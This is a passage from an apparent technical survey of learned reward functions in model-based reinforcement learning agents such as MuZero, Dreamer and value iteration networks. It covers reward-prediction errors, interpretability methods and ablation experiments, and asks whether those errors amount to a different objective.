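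If trained MuZero agents behaved the same way, most of the error that He and colleagues found would come from the predicted states. However, Timor and colleagues didn't test MuZero or Dreamer agents, and infrequent rewards may be much harder to learn than the ones in their environment. Measuring how much of the error comes from the predicted states at every step of He and colleagues' experiments would show whether this is true of the agents they tested.

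Researchers can also test the predicted states without a reward head. Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Dream to Remember*, trained some robot policies to imitate real demonstrations and others to imitate a world model's versions of them. The second group did far worse, so the researchers judged the world model too inaccurate for training a policy by reinforcement learning.

### The right reward for the wrong state

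Splitting the error can be misleading when the imagined state could never occur. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, gives the example of a video game in which shooting the middle of a target earns 20 points and makes the target explode. Suppose a flawed world model predicts a garbled explosion that the real game never shows. The game's reward function could assign any number to that image and still be right about every real screen. For planning, the best value is 20, because the imagined actions would have hit the middle of the target in the real game.

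Talvitie therefore runs the model and the environment side by side with the same actions, and compares the reward predicted in each imagined state with the actual reward at the same step. The difference, the *hallucinated reward error*, is the left-hand side of the split above. It can be small even if the imagined states are wrong. Talvitie proves that, for deterministic environments and actions chosen without looking at the state, it gives a tighter bound on value errors than the sum of separate reward and state errors.

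The same idea suggests training the reward head on imagined states paired with the rewards the environment actually gave. In Talvitie's experiments, this could greatly improve planning with a flawed model, while planning with a "perfect" reward function could fail badly. A learned reward can thus compensate for a fault elsewhere in the agent, so replacing it with the environment's own reward function may make behaviour worse.

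### Rewards that Dreamer fails to predict

In Dreamer agents, the reward head can be wrong even about recorded experience. Lee, Abbeel and Lee (*DreamSmooth*, 2023) plotted DreamerV3's predicted rewards against actual rewards over test episodes and found that it missed many rare rewards. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, the agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, such as collecting water. DreamerV3's reward head failed to predict most of these rewards.

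Lee and colleagues blame the difficulty of predicting exactly when a reward arrives. If a reward of 1 arrives at step 4 and the reward head predicts it at step 5, the error is 1 at each step and the total squared error is 2. Predicting 0 throughout gives a total of 1, so a head that can't reliably predict the exact step gets a lower error by predicting no reward. DreamerV3 uses a different loss, but Lee and colleagues found the same problem with that loss and with two common alternatives. A larger reward head made almost no difference. Showing the rare rewards more often in training helped, but less than their own solution.

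The missing predictions affected what the agents learned. In one task, a robot arm had to push a block into a bin, push another off the table and press a button, with a reward of 300 for each. The reward head didn't reliably detect that the second step was complete, and the agent got stuck after learning the first. This isn't pseudo-alignment, because the learned reward was already wrong in training. (Lee and colleagues describe a DreamerV3 critic that learns only from predicted rewards. Training the critic on observed rewards as well, as the version described earlier does, may reduce the problem.)

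Their solution, DreamSmooth, spreads each reward over neighbouring steps before training. For example, a reward of 1 might become 1/9 on each of nine steps, which keeps the total the same. Training then penalises a slightly early or late prediction much less. In Crafter, the reward head became better at predicting 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents ever reached. Lee and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was more than half of the target at the exact step. The targets for the DreamSmooth agent were the smoothed rewards, so the two agents were not scored in quite the same way.

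Performance improved greatly on the robot arm task and two others. But in Crafter, two of the three smoothing methods made the agent worse than ordinary DreamerV3, even though its reward head predicted more of the real rewards. Those two methods spread rewards backwards in time, so the reward head had to predict achievements before they happened, and it also predicted some that never did. When Lee and colleagues compared three versions of one method, spreading rewards only to later steps worked best and spreading them only to earlier steps worked worst. Measurements of reward prediction therefore need to count false predictions as well as the real rewards an agent predicts.

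DreamSmooth also shows why a mismatch on individual steps can be harmless. Lee and colleagues prove that spreading rewards only to later steps is a form of potential-based shaping, with a potential that depends on the agent's recent history. The predictions of a reward head trained this way differ from the actual reward at almost every step around a reward, but the optimal policy is the same. The proof doesn't cover methods that also spread rewards to earlier steps.

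### Training the reward head on imagined states

A reward head that works on real observations may still fail in imagination, where its inputs come from the world model. In *Perception into Imagination*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) used an approach close to Talvitie's idea and gave DreamerV3's reward head extra training on imagined states. They started the world model from a recorded situation, fed it the next 15 recorded actions without further observations, and trained the reward head to predict the rewards that had actually followed. The extra loss changed only the reward head.

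This had mixed results on its own in tasks where agents had to find their way back to objects in a maze. The average return rose by 2.74 in one environment, fell by 4.39 in another, and rose by 0.57 in a third, where the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

The full method worked better, with an average return of 30.37 in the largest maze, against 23.37 for an agent that used the memory only in its policy network and value head and lacked the extra loss. The full method also gives the reward head an explicit memory of where the target is, and updates the target's direction and distance as the agent moves in imagination. The reward head also became better at anticipating arrivals at targets that the agent remembered but couldn't see. Li and colleagues scored this by subtracting the reward predicted at other times from the reward predicted around arrivals. In the smaller maze,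 giving the reward head access to the memory raised this score from 0.154 to 0.587.

The memory did harm if it wasn't updated. When Li and colleagues kept the target's direction and distance fixed while the agent moved in imagination, giving the reward head access to those values cut the average return in one environment from 18.52 to 3.37. The reward head was learning from outdated information about the target, so the problem was its input, not a preference for some other goal.

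### Small gaps and large gaps

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) report one of the smallest gaps between predicted and actual returns. They combined Dreamer with a planner that adjusts the policy's proposed actions to increase the predicted return, and tested it on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum that the agent has to swing upright. The predicted and actual returns were close in three training runs with ten test episodes each. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the gap was small because the planner looked only a short way ahead, and that replanning at every step may also have helped. But the agent did badly on Acrobot, with an average return of 147 out of a possible 1,000. Most steps must have given little reward, so even a reward head that always predicted low rewards would have been fairly accurate.

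Accurate reward predictions don't guarantee accurate planning. TD-MPC2's reward head covers only the first three steps of each plan and a value estimate covers the rest, so checking the reward head alone would miss errors in the value estimate. Other experiments found such errors. In a task where a simulated dog has to run, TD-MPC2's value estimates were too high early in training and too low at the end. In a related agent, episodes with larger value errors tended to have lower returns, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.74 depending on how the agent chose its actions.

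*Rollback* (2026) took the actions from eight failed attempts by a real robot to extract a block and ran each set five times in a world model. The reward model scored none of the 40 runs as a success. That is encouraging, but a model that never scored anything as a success would have passed the same test. The test also used only recorded actions, whereas a planner might find actions that the reward model wrongly scores as successful.

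Hafner and colleagues state on the Dreamer 4 project page that the reward model accurately identifies success even in imagined scenes, but they give no error rate there. Dreamer 4 benefits from imagination training, which suggests that its learned reward is useful but doesn't show how often it is wrong.

An average can also hide the errors that matter most. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards for a driving agent, using the same actions in the world model and the environment. As with MuZero, the error grew with the number of imagined steps. The world model accurately predicted the near-zero rewards of ordinary driving but predicted too many large penalties, which suggests that it overestimated how often the car would crash or leave the road.

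*When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026) reports the largest gap, for DreamerV3 on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal. After 500,000 steps, the average imagined reward was reportedly 1.50, which is 50 times the average of 0.030 in the agent's stored experience. The agent's return in test episodes stayed below 0.05. With more frequent rewards, the gap almost disappeared.

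These figures shouldn't carry much weight. Khassanov presents them as averages over five training runs, but the published summary doesn't specify which states or how many steps went into each average, so it's unclear how the numbers were obtained. The same summary reports a 14-fold improvement from three proposed remedies, but labels that improvement "model-predicted". The ratio of predicted to actual reward, calculated from the published figures, is 50 after 100,000 steps, 67 after 300,000 and 50 after 500,000, whereas it would be expected to grow if exploitation had gradually set in.

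Even if the numbers are correct, they come from different situations. The current policy generated the trajectories behind the imagined rewards inside the world model, while earlier policies generated the stored experience by acting in the environment. The ratio therefore combines errors in the reward head, errors in the predicted states and real differences in behaviour.

### What could reconcile them

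Lee and colleagues found that DreamerV3's reward head missed rare rewards but seldom predicted false ones, while Khassanov reports predicted reward far above actual reward. Both findings could be true, because Lee and colleagues examined real episodes and Khassanov examined trajectories that the policy had learned to produce in imagination. For example, if the reward head wrongly predicts a reward of 1 in one of every 1,000 imagined states, the average error on an ordinary path is only 0.001. The average error rises to 0.5 if the policy learns to spend half its imagined time in those states.

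Such errors look even larger as ratios when the real reward is rare. An average overestimate of 0.03 makes the predicted reward twice the real reward if the real reward averages 0.03 per step, but only 3% higher if it averages 1. The ratio is a poor measure of how much the error affects the agent's choices.

It also matters whether real experience can correct the error. DreamerV3 can correct its reward head's predictions for states it visits. But if the overrated state exists only in imagination, like Talvitie's garbled explosion, the agent can never reach it. The agent may collect data on the real results of its actions without ever directly correcting the reward predicted for the imagined state.

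A better comparison would start the world model and the simulator from the same states and run three sets of actions in each: recorded actions, the policy's current actions, and actions a planner chose for their high predicted return. At each step, researchers would record the environment reward and the reward head's predictions for the real and imagined states. If predicted and actual rewards differ greatly only for the planner's actions, the search is finding rare errors. If the predictions are wrong even for real states, the error is in the reward head itself.

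### When an error amounts to a different objective

One possible test is whether the error changes how the agent ranks policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when the reverse is true in the environment. This test ignores harmless changes such as doubling every reward. However, the paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable, so nearly every learned model would count as having a different objective.

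It is more useful to ask why the agent makes the wrong choice. Consider again the corridor with three squares, a red crate at the left end and a blue door at the right. Three agents start on square 2, and each has one fault:

| Fault | First move | First move if its predicted states are corrected | First move if the crate and door swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world model confuses left and right | Left | Right | Right |
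| The reward head gives 1 for anything red instead of for the door | Left | Left | Right |
| The reward head is correct, except that it gives 1.2 for stepping from square 2 to square 1 | Left | Left | Left |

All three agents make the same mistake at first. The agent that confuses left and right is trying to reach the door, so correcting its predicted states fixes its behaviour. The agent that values red things has a different objective in the ordinary sense, because it follows the crate wherever the crate goes.

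The agent with the stray reward of 1.2 is harder to classify. Its search maximizes a different function from the environment reward, so it has a different mesa-objective under the formal definition. But knowing about the stray reward helps us little in predicting what the agent would do in another corridor. Calling an error a different objective is most informative when the error recurs with a recognizable feature in new situations, because we can then predict what the agent will pursue there.

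Timor and colleagues' results on noisy rewards help explain why consistent errors matter more than random ones. They consider a basic policy gradient method that uses the environment's true dynamics. If each observed reward contains independent random noise with a mean of zero, the average policy update stays the same, and collecting more trajectories reduces the effect of the noise. But if the learned reward is r + b, where r is the true reward and b is a fixed error for each state and action, the average update pushes the policy toward higher return under r + b, and collecting more trajectories doesn't remove b. The average update is unaffected by b only if changing the policy doesn't change the expected total of b, as with correct potential-based shaping.

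A frozen reward head makes the same error every time it receives the same input, so its errors act like b rather than random noise. The reward head is frozen in the last phase of Dreamer 4's training. In DreamerV3 it keeps learning, and errors that soon disappear have less time to shape the policy.

By this standard, the clearest case of a different objective in these studies is the robot arm that got stuck after its first task. Its reward head consistently failed to predict a reward that the environment gave, and the policy learned from those predictions. MuZero's prediction errors may come mostly from wrong predicted states, and the driving agent's excess penalties could come from either wrong predicted states or errors in the reward head. None of these experiments separated the rewarded object from the features that accompanied it in training, so they don't show whether a reward head had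 learned the wrong feature.

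## What has been found by looking inside the learned parts

Measuring a reward head's errors doesn't show whether it responds to doors or to the colour red. Looking inside it might, and these agents are attractive partly because their objective seems open to inspection. But a reward head could be open to inspection in three ways. Researchers can *locate* it if they can point to it in the program and in the computer's memory. They can *query* it if they can choose its inputs, such as a picture of a red crate, and see what reward it predicts. They can *read* it if they can work out how it gets from input to prediction, for example by finding that it counts red pixels and ignores the door's shape.

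Researchers can easily locate the parts of these agents because engineers labelled them, but Byrnes pointed out that this doesn't make the parts interpretable. Querying a part is also easy with real observations, but to query it about an imagined situation, the researcher has to know what the latent state stands for. Reading what a part has learned is the hardest, and it would help most in predicting what an agent will pursue in new situations.

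### The reward maps of value iteration networks

A value iteration network's learned reward is easy to plot, because the network assigns one number to each square of a map. Tamar and colleagues plotted it for a sample map from their grid experiment. Although the network was trained without any rewards, the reward it learned was strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. The value function peaked at the goal and rose towards it around the obstacles.

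The numbers at the obstacles in such a map show where the agent can go rather than what it dislikes. In *Gated Path Planning Networks*, Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) found a large negative reward on every wall of a maze, although the agent could never enter a wall. They call this a workaround, because the filters cannot represent blocked moves. Only the number at the goal clearly shows what the agent is pursuing.

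*Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* trained a value iteration network on 4,000 mazes and found that, in 24.6% of states, the network scored at least one move into a wall as high as or higher than a legal move.

This raises the question of whether the planning module really performs value iteration. It certainly repeats a weighted sum and a maximum, but that amounts to value iteration on the maze only if the weights describe how the agent moves. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* lists several ways in which the design departs from the textbook algorithm:

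- The maximum includes illegal moves.
- The reward belongs to a square rather than a move, so the network can't penalize one particular step between two squares.
- Rewards and values pass through separate filters, so the planner can use one set of movements to collect rewards and another to pass values along.

The weights don't have to be probabilities either, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*.

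Experiments also suggest that the trained networks follow value iteration only loosely. Exact value iteration gets closer to the correct values with every sweep, but Wang and colleagues found no clear improvement when they gave ordinary value iteration networks more sweeps. This is weak evidence, because more sweeps make a network deeper, and very deep networks are hard to train. Lee and colleagues got the best results in two of their three kinds of maze with filters that reached two squares away, although the agent could move only one square at a time.

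Lee and colleagues then replaced the sum and maximum with an LSTM, which has no built-in connection to value iteration. In mazes with moves in four directions, the new network found a shortest path from 99.2% of positions, compared with 93.9% for the value iteration network. Finding good routes is therefore poor evidence that a network computes values. The original network did surprisingly well when the agent had to turn before moving in a new direction. The researchers took a preliminary look at its weights and rewards but could not tell why.

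### Redesigns that are easier to read

Some later versions bring the module closer to real value iteration. Wang and colleagues let the network predict separate filters for each square from the map, and forced the weights to be probabilities. The planner can then represent a wall as a blocked move instead of a penalty. With 5,000 layers, this network succeeded on 88.65% of tasks in 100×100 mazes where the shortest path was 1,200 to 1,800 steps long. The original design succeeded on none of them. (An earlier version, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, reached hundreds of layers by adding gates and an exploration module to the planner.)

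The reward function in the 5,000-layer network is easy to interpret. It depends on one square at a time, and each square is a wall, an open space or the goal, so three numbers describe the whole function. It is this simple because the input already marks the goal, which also means the network can't learn to reward some other feature in its place. When Tamar and colleagues trained a network to plan routes from photographs of Mars, it had to infer the obstacles from the terrain, and they used a deeper network to produce the reward map. A researcher can plot that map too, but the plot doesn't show which features of the photograph produced it.

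*Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* proposes a design called CALVIN, which learns separately which moves are possible. CALVIN failed to prefer legal moves in only 1.6% of states, and its rewards and values play their usual roles in value iteration. Its reward maps still need interpretation, because in mazes where the agent could see only its surroundings, CALVIN predicted high rewards for declaring the task done at the target and also on squares it had not yet explored.

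The high rewards could mean that the network had learned to value novelty or was estimating the chance that the target was there. In three-dimensional mazes, a single peak around the target replaced them once the target came into view. This fits the second explanation better, though the map alone doesn't show which is correct.

### MuZero's imagined states drift away from observed ones

MuZero has no explicit map of its environment that researchers could plot. Schrittwieser et al. let the agent learn whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate, so its latent states need not resemble anything in the environment.

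In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) studied small MuZero agents on MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. The car's position and velocity describe the situation completely. The agents' latent states had four or eight numbers, which the researchers projected onto three dimensions. The encoder had largely recovered the grid of positions and velocities, though bent and stretched. Situations with similar values lay close together, while situations that looked alike but were many steps apart lay far from each other.

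The program rescales each latent state so that its smallest number is 0 and its largest is 1. This makes the numbers in these plots cluster at 0 and 1, so that pattern doesn't reflect what the agent learned.

De Vries and colleagues then traced a successful episode through the latent space in two ways. They first encoded every observation, then encoded only the first one and let the dynamics function predict the later latent states from the recorded actions. Both paths represent the same episode, but across experiments they repeatedly ended up in different regions of the latent space. MuZero's loss doesn't penalize this divergence as long as both paths lead to the right rewards, values and policies.

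The drift doesn't mean the predictions were wrong. When de Vries and colleagues let agents see the environment only once every ten steps, all of them still solved the task. This test used only one run of each version.

However, the drift makes imagined states harder to interpret. Suppose an agent in the corridor has latent states of two numbers, and its reward head outputs the first one. The encoder represents the door as (1, 0) and everything else as (0, 1), but the dynamics function represents an imagined door as (1, 1). The reward head correctly predicts 1 for both doors. A researcher who studied only encoded observations might conclude that a second number of 0 means "door", and would then fail to recognize the imagined door. Most of the states the planner evaluates are imagined, so a method that works only on encoded observations misses most of them.

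Extra losses can reduce the drift. De Vries and colleagues tried one that pulls each predicted state towards the encoding of the actual observation, much like EfficientZero's consistency loss, and another that trains a decoder to recover the observation from the predicted state. Both brought the two paths closer together, and the first worked better. They also sped up learning on MountainCar, but not on the pole-balancing task Cart Pole.

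### Decoding MuZero's plans

A decoder can also turn latent states into pictures. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero agents with decoders on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They compared the decoded pictures with the real boards and screens.

| | Encoded from a real observation | Predicted several steps ahead |
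|---|---|---|
| Go and Gomoku | Stones mostly accurate | Good for a few steps, blurry after 20 |
| Atari games | Outlines mostly right, but Breakout's ball was missing and Ms. Pacman's ghosts were blurry | More errors with every step, especially in small moving objects |

These results come from situations late in training. The pictures were worse for situations from the earliest games, which differed from what the agents had seen recently. Bricks, ghosts and balls became blurry or disappeared, and stones appeared where there were none.

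It is hard to draw conclusions from such a picture because a decoder can omit something that the agent uses, as it did with the ball. A Breakout player scores when the ball hits a brick, and this agent scored 359 points on average, so it must have had some information about where the ball was. The decoder could leave the ball out and still have a low error because the ball covers only a few pixels. A decoder can also show details that the reward and value heads ignore.

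The decoder also changes the agent, because Guei and colleagues trained it jointly with MuZero, so its loss shaped the latent states it was meant to decode. The table below compares agents trained with and without a decoder. Board-game scores are Elo ratings, with the agent without a decoder set to 1,000.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 |
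| Breakout | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder has no significant overall effect on play, but agents trained with and without it may still represent the game differently. In Breakout, the decoded pictures were mostly wrong when the decoder's loss had a low weight and much better when the weight was high, while the scores stayed between 331 and 384 with no clear trend. An agent can play about equally well whether its latent states are easy or hard to decode. Training a decoder afterwards, with the agent's weights frozen, would avoid changing the agent, but the pictures might be worse.

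### Values after the game is over

MuZero's search isn't given the rules, so it can continue past the end of a game or place a stone on an occupied point. Guei and colleagues decoded the states in a Gomoku search tree into pictures, which were clear for legal positions and blurry for impossible ones. Blur may therefore be a useful sign that a state is unfamiliar to the agent. A clear picture is less informative, since Tian and colleagues found that the predicted states in failed plans usually looked realistic.

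In one branch of the tree, Black had already won, but the search continued until White also had five in a row. The value head still strongly favoured Black. If its estimate depended only on whether White had five in a row, it should have moved towards White. Querying a value head can thus reveal something about its objective, though this is a single case.

To test this more widely, Guei and colleagues continued 500 games for 100 imagined steps past the end. The value estimates stayed close to the true result for about 10 steps. A search reaches more of these impossible positions when the game is near its end or when it runs more simulations. In board games, where no reward head scores plans, errors in these estimates could directly affect the agent's choice of move.

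Guei and colleagues suggest that MuZero can tolerate inaccurate values because the search averages many of them, and overestimates cancel underestimates. In Go, averages over several steps were more accurate than single estimates. But they measured this along recorded games. A search visits a branch more often if its estimated values are high, so it may collect overestimates that don't cancel. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman performance fell once the search ran thousands of them.

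### What Dreamer's pictures leave out

Dreamer's standard design includes a decoder, so researchers can look at imagined scenes without altering the agent. They might see that an imagined path through the corridor ends at the red door. But the picture would look the same whether the reward head had learned to give high reward to doors or to red things. The decoder and the reward head both use the latent state, and the picture doesn't show which parts of that state affect the reward.

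*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) notes that a latent state trained only to reconstruct observations may keep irrelevant detail. It also lists hard-to-interpret states among the limitations of Dreamer and related models.

Decoding the latent state into something other than images can help. *SkyDreamer* (2025), which adapts DreamerV3 to drone racing, decodes it into quantities such as the drone's position, velocity and attitude (its orientation in the air). Image reconstructions are often blurry, whereas these numbers directly give the model's estimate of the drone's state. If the environment reward depends only on such quantities, a researcher could calculate it for an imagined state and compare it with the reward head's prediction. However, SkyDreamer's world model learns from information that standard DreamerV3 doesn't receive, so it is again a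 different agent.

Another option is to restrict what the reward head can use. *CausalDreamer* (2026) does this for pretrained video-generation models rather than for Dreamer. It divides the latent state into four groups, by whether the content is controllable and whether it is relevant to reward, and gives the reward predictor only the two reward-relevant groups. This narrows down where to look, but if every door in training is red, both shape and colour predict the reward, and the division doesn't ensure that they are separated.

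### Changing a feature to see what depends on it

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examined two world models other than Dreamer, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. Simple linear probes could recover object positions and the score from the models' internal activations, and more complex probes did only slightly better. Zhang then shifted the activations in the directions the probes had found, and the models' predictions changed accordingly. Unlike a decoded picture, this is evidence that the models use the information.

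The same method could test a reward head. In the corridor, a researcher would use probes to find one direction in the latent space for "door" and another for "red", then shift a state along each and see which shift raised the predicted reward. Training the probes to separate the two would require examples of blue doors and red crates, because every door in the original corridor is red. The researcher could then show those examples directly to the reward head instead of shifting states. Shifting would still be useful for imagined states, which have no picture to show, provided that the probes also work on them.

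### How transparent each agent is

On this evidence, the agents differ mainly in how well researchers can query them about imagined situations and read what their learned parts compute.

| Agent | Locate | Query | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration network | Yes, the reward map | Yes, with any map as input | Partly. The reward of each square is visible, but it may also represent obstacles, and with photographs its source is unclear |
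| MuZero, Atari | Yes, the reward and value heads | Yes for real screens. For imagined states, the output is hard to interpret without a decoder | No |
| MuZero, board games | Yes, the value head | Yes for real boards. With a decoder, also for imagined positions a few moves ahead | No |
| DreamerV3 | Yes, though the actor chooses the actions | Yes for real observations. Decoded images help with imagined states but can omit details | No |

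Even when a reward head is labelled, working out how it works takes detailed analysis. Taufeeque and colleagues analysed a Sokoban network that has no labelled planner or reward head, yet they explained more about how it chooses its moves than any of these studies explain about how a reward head computes its prediction.

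## Experiments that replace or remove parts of the agent

A learned reward could be accurate and easy to read and still have little effect on what the agent does. In MuZero, for example, the policy network might already favour the right moves, so the search only confirms them. The learned reward is the agent's objective only to the extent that the agent uses it to choose plans. Researchers can test how much the agent does so by removing or replacing one part of it and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

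### Searching without the policy network

He and colleagues did this with the MuZero agents whose prediction errors they had measured. They kept the tree search but ran it on either the learned model or the true simulator, using either the policy network's probabilities or equal probabilities for every action, which they call "free search". They also removed the value head. Whenever the search reached a new state, it continued from there with random actions and added up the rewards, so with the learned model, only the learned reward scored plans.

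| Environment | Free search with the learned model | Learned model guided by the policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, but much worse than with the simulator | Better than the policy network alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the policy network alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy network alone |

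He et al. suspected that the policy network helps by keeping the search on paths where the model is accurate. They had already found that the model made larger errors on action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. To check, they recorded the paths the search followed in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. The model's predictions were more accurate when the policy network guided the search than when the search ran without it.

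The environment with states A and B shows how strong this effect can be. In B, "exit" earns 1 and "back" earns nothing, but suppose the reward head wrongly predicts 0.3 for "back", which makes circling look better than leaving. Suppose also that "exit" has a rescaled average of 1 and that an untried action counts as 0. If the policy network gives the two actions equal probabilities, MuZero's formula makes the search try "back" within about six simulations, and the search can then find the falsely predicted reward from circling. If the policy network gives "back" a probability of 1%, the search needs more than 4,000 simulations to try it, and Atari MuZero runs only 50. The agent therefore leaves correctly, while someone who looked only at the reward head would wrongly predict that it circles.

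The policy network therefore partly determines what the agent pursues. It selects which plans the learned reward scores, and it can both hide errors in that reward and introduce preferences that do not come from it.

Free search was a hard test, though, because its paths could run for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, and the models had learned to predict only 5 or 10. The extra steps may explain some of the failures. MuZero normally avoids such long paths by relying on its value head, and with that head, the search did substantially better than the policy network alone in all three environments. In Breakout, the advantage disappeared when He and colleagues removed the value head, which suggests that it came more from the value head than from the learned reward.

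### Removing the search

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, asked when MuZero needs its search. MuZero uses search to produce targets for the policy network, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions in the final test. They trained versions that kept only some of these uses on eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, 9×9 Go and controlling simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that 0% is an untrained policy and 100% is the full agent.

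| Where the agent uses the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere; one step of lookahead provides the training targets | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both uses during training | 90.3% |
| Both uses during training, and choosing actions in the test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came from using it during training. Searching at test time helped only a little in most tasks, but it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, the pendulum task. When Hamrick and colleagues switched off search in fully trained agents, the score fell by a median of 7.4 percentage points across the seven tasks other than Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues had earlier found a similar contrast between tasks, with longer searches improving MuZero's play much more in Go than in Ms. Pacman.

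Other agents do well on Atari without searching when they act. In *Muesli*, Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) matched MuZero's Atari results with an agent that learns a model as an additional training task but takes its actions straight from the policy network. A policy can even be much better than the model it was trained with. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) froze the world models of agents that had learned Pong partly from simulated experience, and used those models on their own. The models often predicted the game incorrectly and supported only weak play, although the agents scored highly.

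These results support Turner's view that searching directly on the reward accounts for little of such an agent's optimization, at least outside Go and Acrobot. But they don't show that the learned reward is unimportant, because it may have shaped the policy during training, as it does in Dreamer. MuZero trains its policy network to copy the search, so in familiar situations the two should mostly choose the same actions, and removing the search should change little. Removing it would be more informative in situations where they would choose different actions.

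Hamrick and colleagues came closer to such situations when they tested Minipacman agents in new mazes. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but performance fell sharply beyond that. Searching with the true simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. These agents still did much worse than agents trained directly on the task, because planning with perfect predictions couldn't make up for policy and value heads that generalized badly.

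Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries all actions equally instead of following the policy network. Performance collapsed, even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, the agent has five actions, so five steps of this search try each action once and then pick the one with the highest estimated value. This did far worse than the policy network alone. They attribute this to the value head making its largest errors on actions that the policy rarely takes. The policy network normally keeps the search away from those actions, much as it kept He and colleagues' agents away from errors in the model.

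### When the policy network is part of the score

In ordinary MuZero, the policy network affects the choice of move by directing the simulations. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version that adds the network's preferences directly to the score of each move, so we can calculate how much they contribute to it. They developed this version because MuZero's search can make play worse when it runs only a few simulations.

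For example, suppose three actions have values of 0, 0 and 1, and the policy network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling actions from the policy network earns 0.2 on average. A search that tries only the two most probable actions earns 0 because it never tries the third.

Danihelka and colleagues instead draw a random number g(a) for each action from a Gumbel distribution. The search considers the actions with the highest g(a) + log P(a), where P(a) is the policy network's probability, and finally chooses the one with the highest

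g(a) + log P(a) + (50 + N) · c · Q(a)

Here Q(a) is the value the search found, N is the number of visits to the most visited action, and c is a constant. If the action values are correct, this choice is on average at least as good as following the policy network. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) still uses the method and notes that the guarantee depends on reliable value estimates. If the learned reward is wrong, the search may improve the policy only according to the agent's own estimates.

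In Atari, c is 0.1 and Q is rescaled so that the values in the tree span a range of 1. With two simulations on two different actions, N is 1 and the last term is 5.1 · Q(a). Leaving the random numbers aside, an action with a probability of 20% beats one with 80% only if its value is higher by more than

log(0.8 / 0.2) / 5.1 ≈ 0.27

If the probabilities are 1% and 99%, the difference has to exceed 0.90, which is nearly the whole range. The policy network's output is a term in the quantity that determines this agent's move. Reducing the network's influence doesn't always improve performance. In the Atari game Beam Rider, the agent did worse with large values of c, which give more weight to Q and less to the policy network.

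With this method, the agent learned 9×9 Go reliably with only two simulations per move, while ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer. He and colleagues cite this as strong performance with an extremely small search, but the search was small only in training, and Danihelka and colleagues gave every agent 800 simulations per move when they measured its playing strength. In Ms. Pacman, the agent learned with two simulations and also played with two. *MiniZero* (2023) reports that more simulations can still improve these agents, especially when they need to look further ahead.

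By 2022 the evidence suggested that a very small search could be enough to train a good policy, and that in many games the policy then needed little search to act well, though it didn't suggest that search was unnecessary in Go.

### Planners that fail with a good model

In 2026, several studies replaced parts of planners that, unlike MuZero, have no value head or policy network. Like the planner that Tian and colleagues tested, these planners typically minimize the predicted distance to a goal image rather than maximize a learned reward. The studies still help to separate bad predictions from bad scoring and bad searching.

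*IMWM* (2026) gave such a planner perfect predictions without changing its objective or search budget. Performance barely improved, and on one task it got worse. The remaining failures occurred because the search hadn't found good actions. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) also replaced the learned model with the real simulator on sixteen robot-arm tasks, and found that planning still failed when the target lay beyond the end of the imagined path.

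*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) came to a similar conclusion about a two-room navigation task. The planner reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away but 26% of those 100 steps away. Better predictions didn't explain success on the distant goals, because the least accurate one-step predictor among three saved versions of the model was the best at long-range planning. The paper concludes that the model already contained what was needed, but the planner's objective couldn't use it.

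The timing of the score can matter too. Many planners imagine H steps, carry out only the first K, and then plan again. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, point out that a planner that scores only the state at step H may never reach that state, because it replans before then. Scoring the state at step K instead repaired performance on two standard tasks, including navigation between two rooms. Adding up costs along the whole path substantially repaired performance on a wider set of tasks.

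They then tested a harder version of the two-room task in which the direct way towards the goal was misleading. Of the single-number scores they tried, some of which included a learned value, the best led the agent to the goal only 26.5% of the time. A planner that headed for intermediate waypoints and used a separate controller to reach each one succeeded 78.8% to 92.7% of the time. However, retrieving the nearest recorded example also worked well, so the improvement doesn't show that the waypoint planner was reasoning better about the future.

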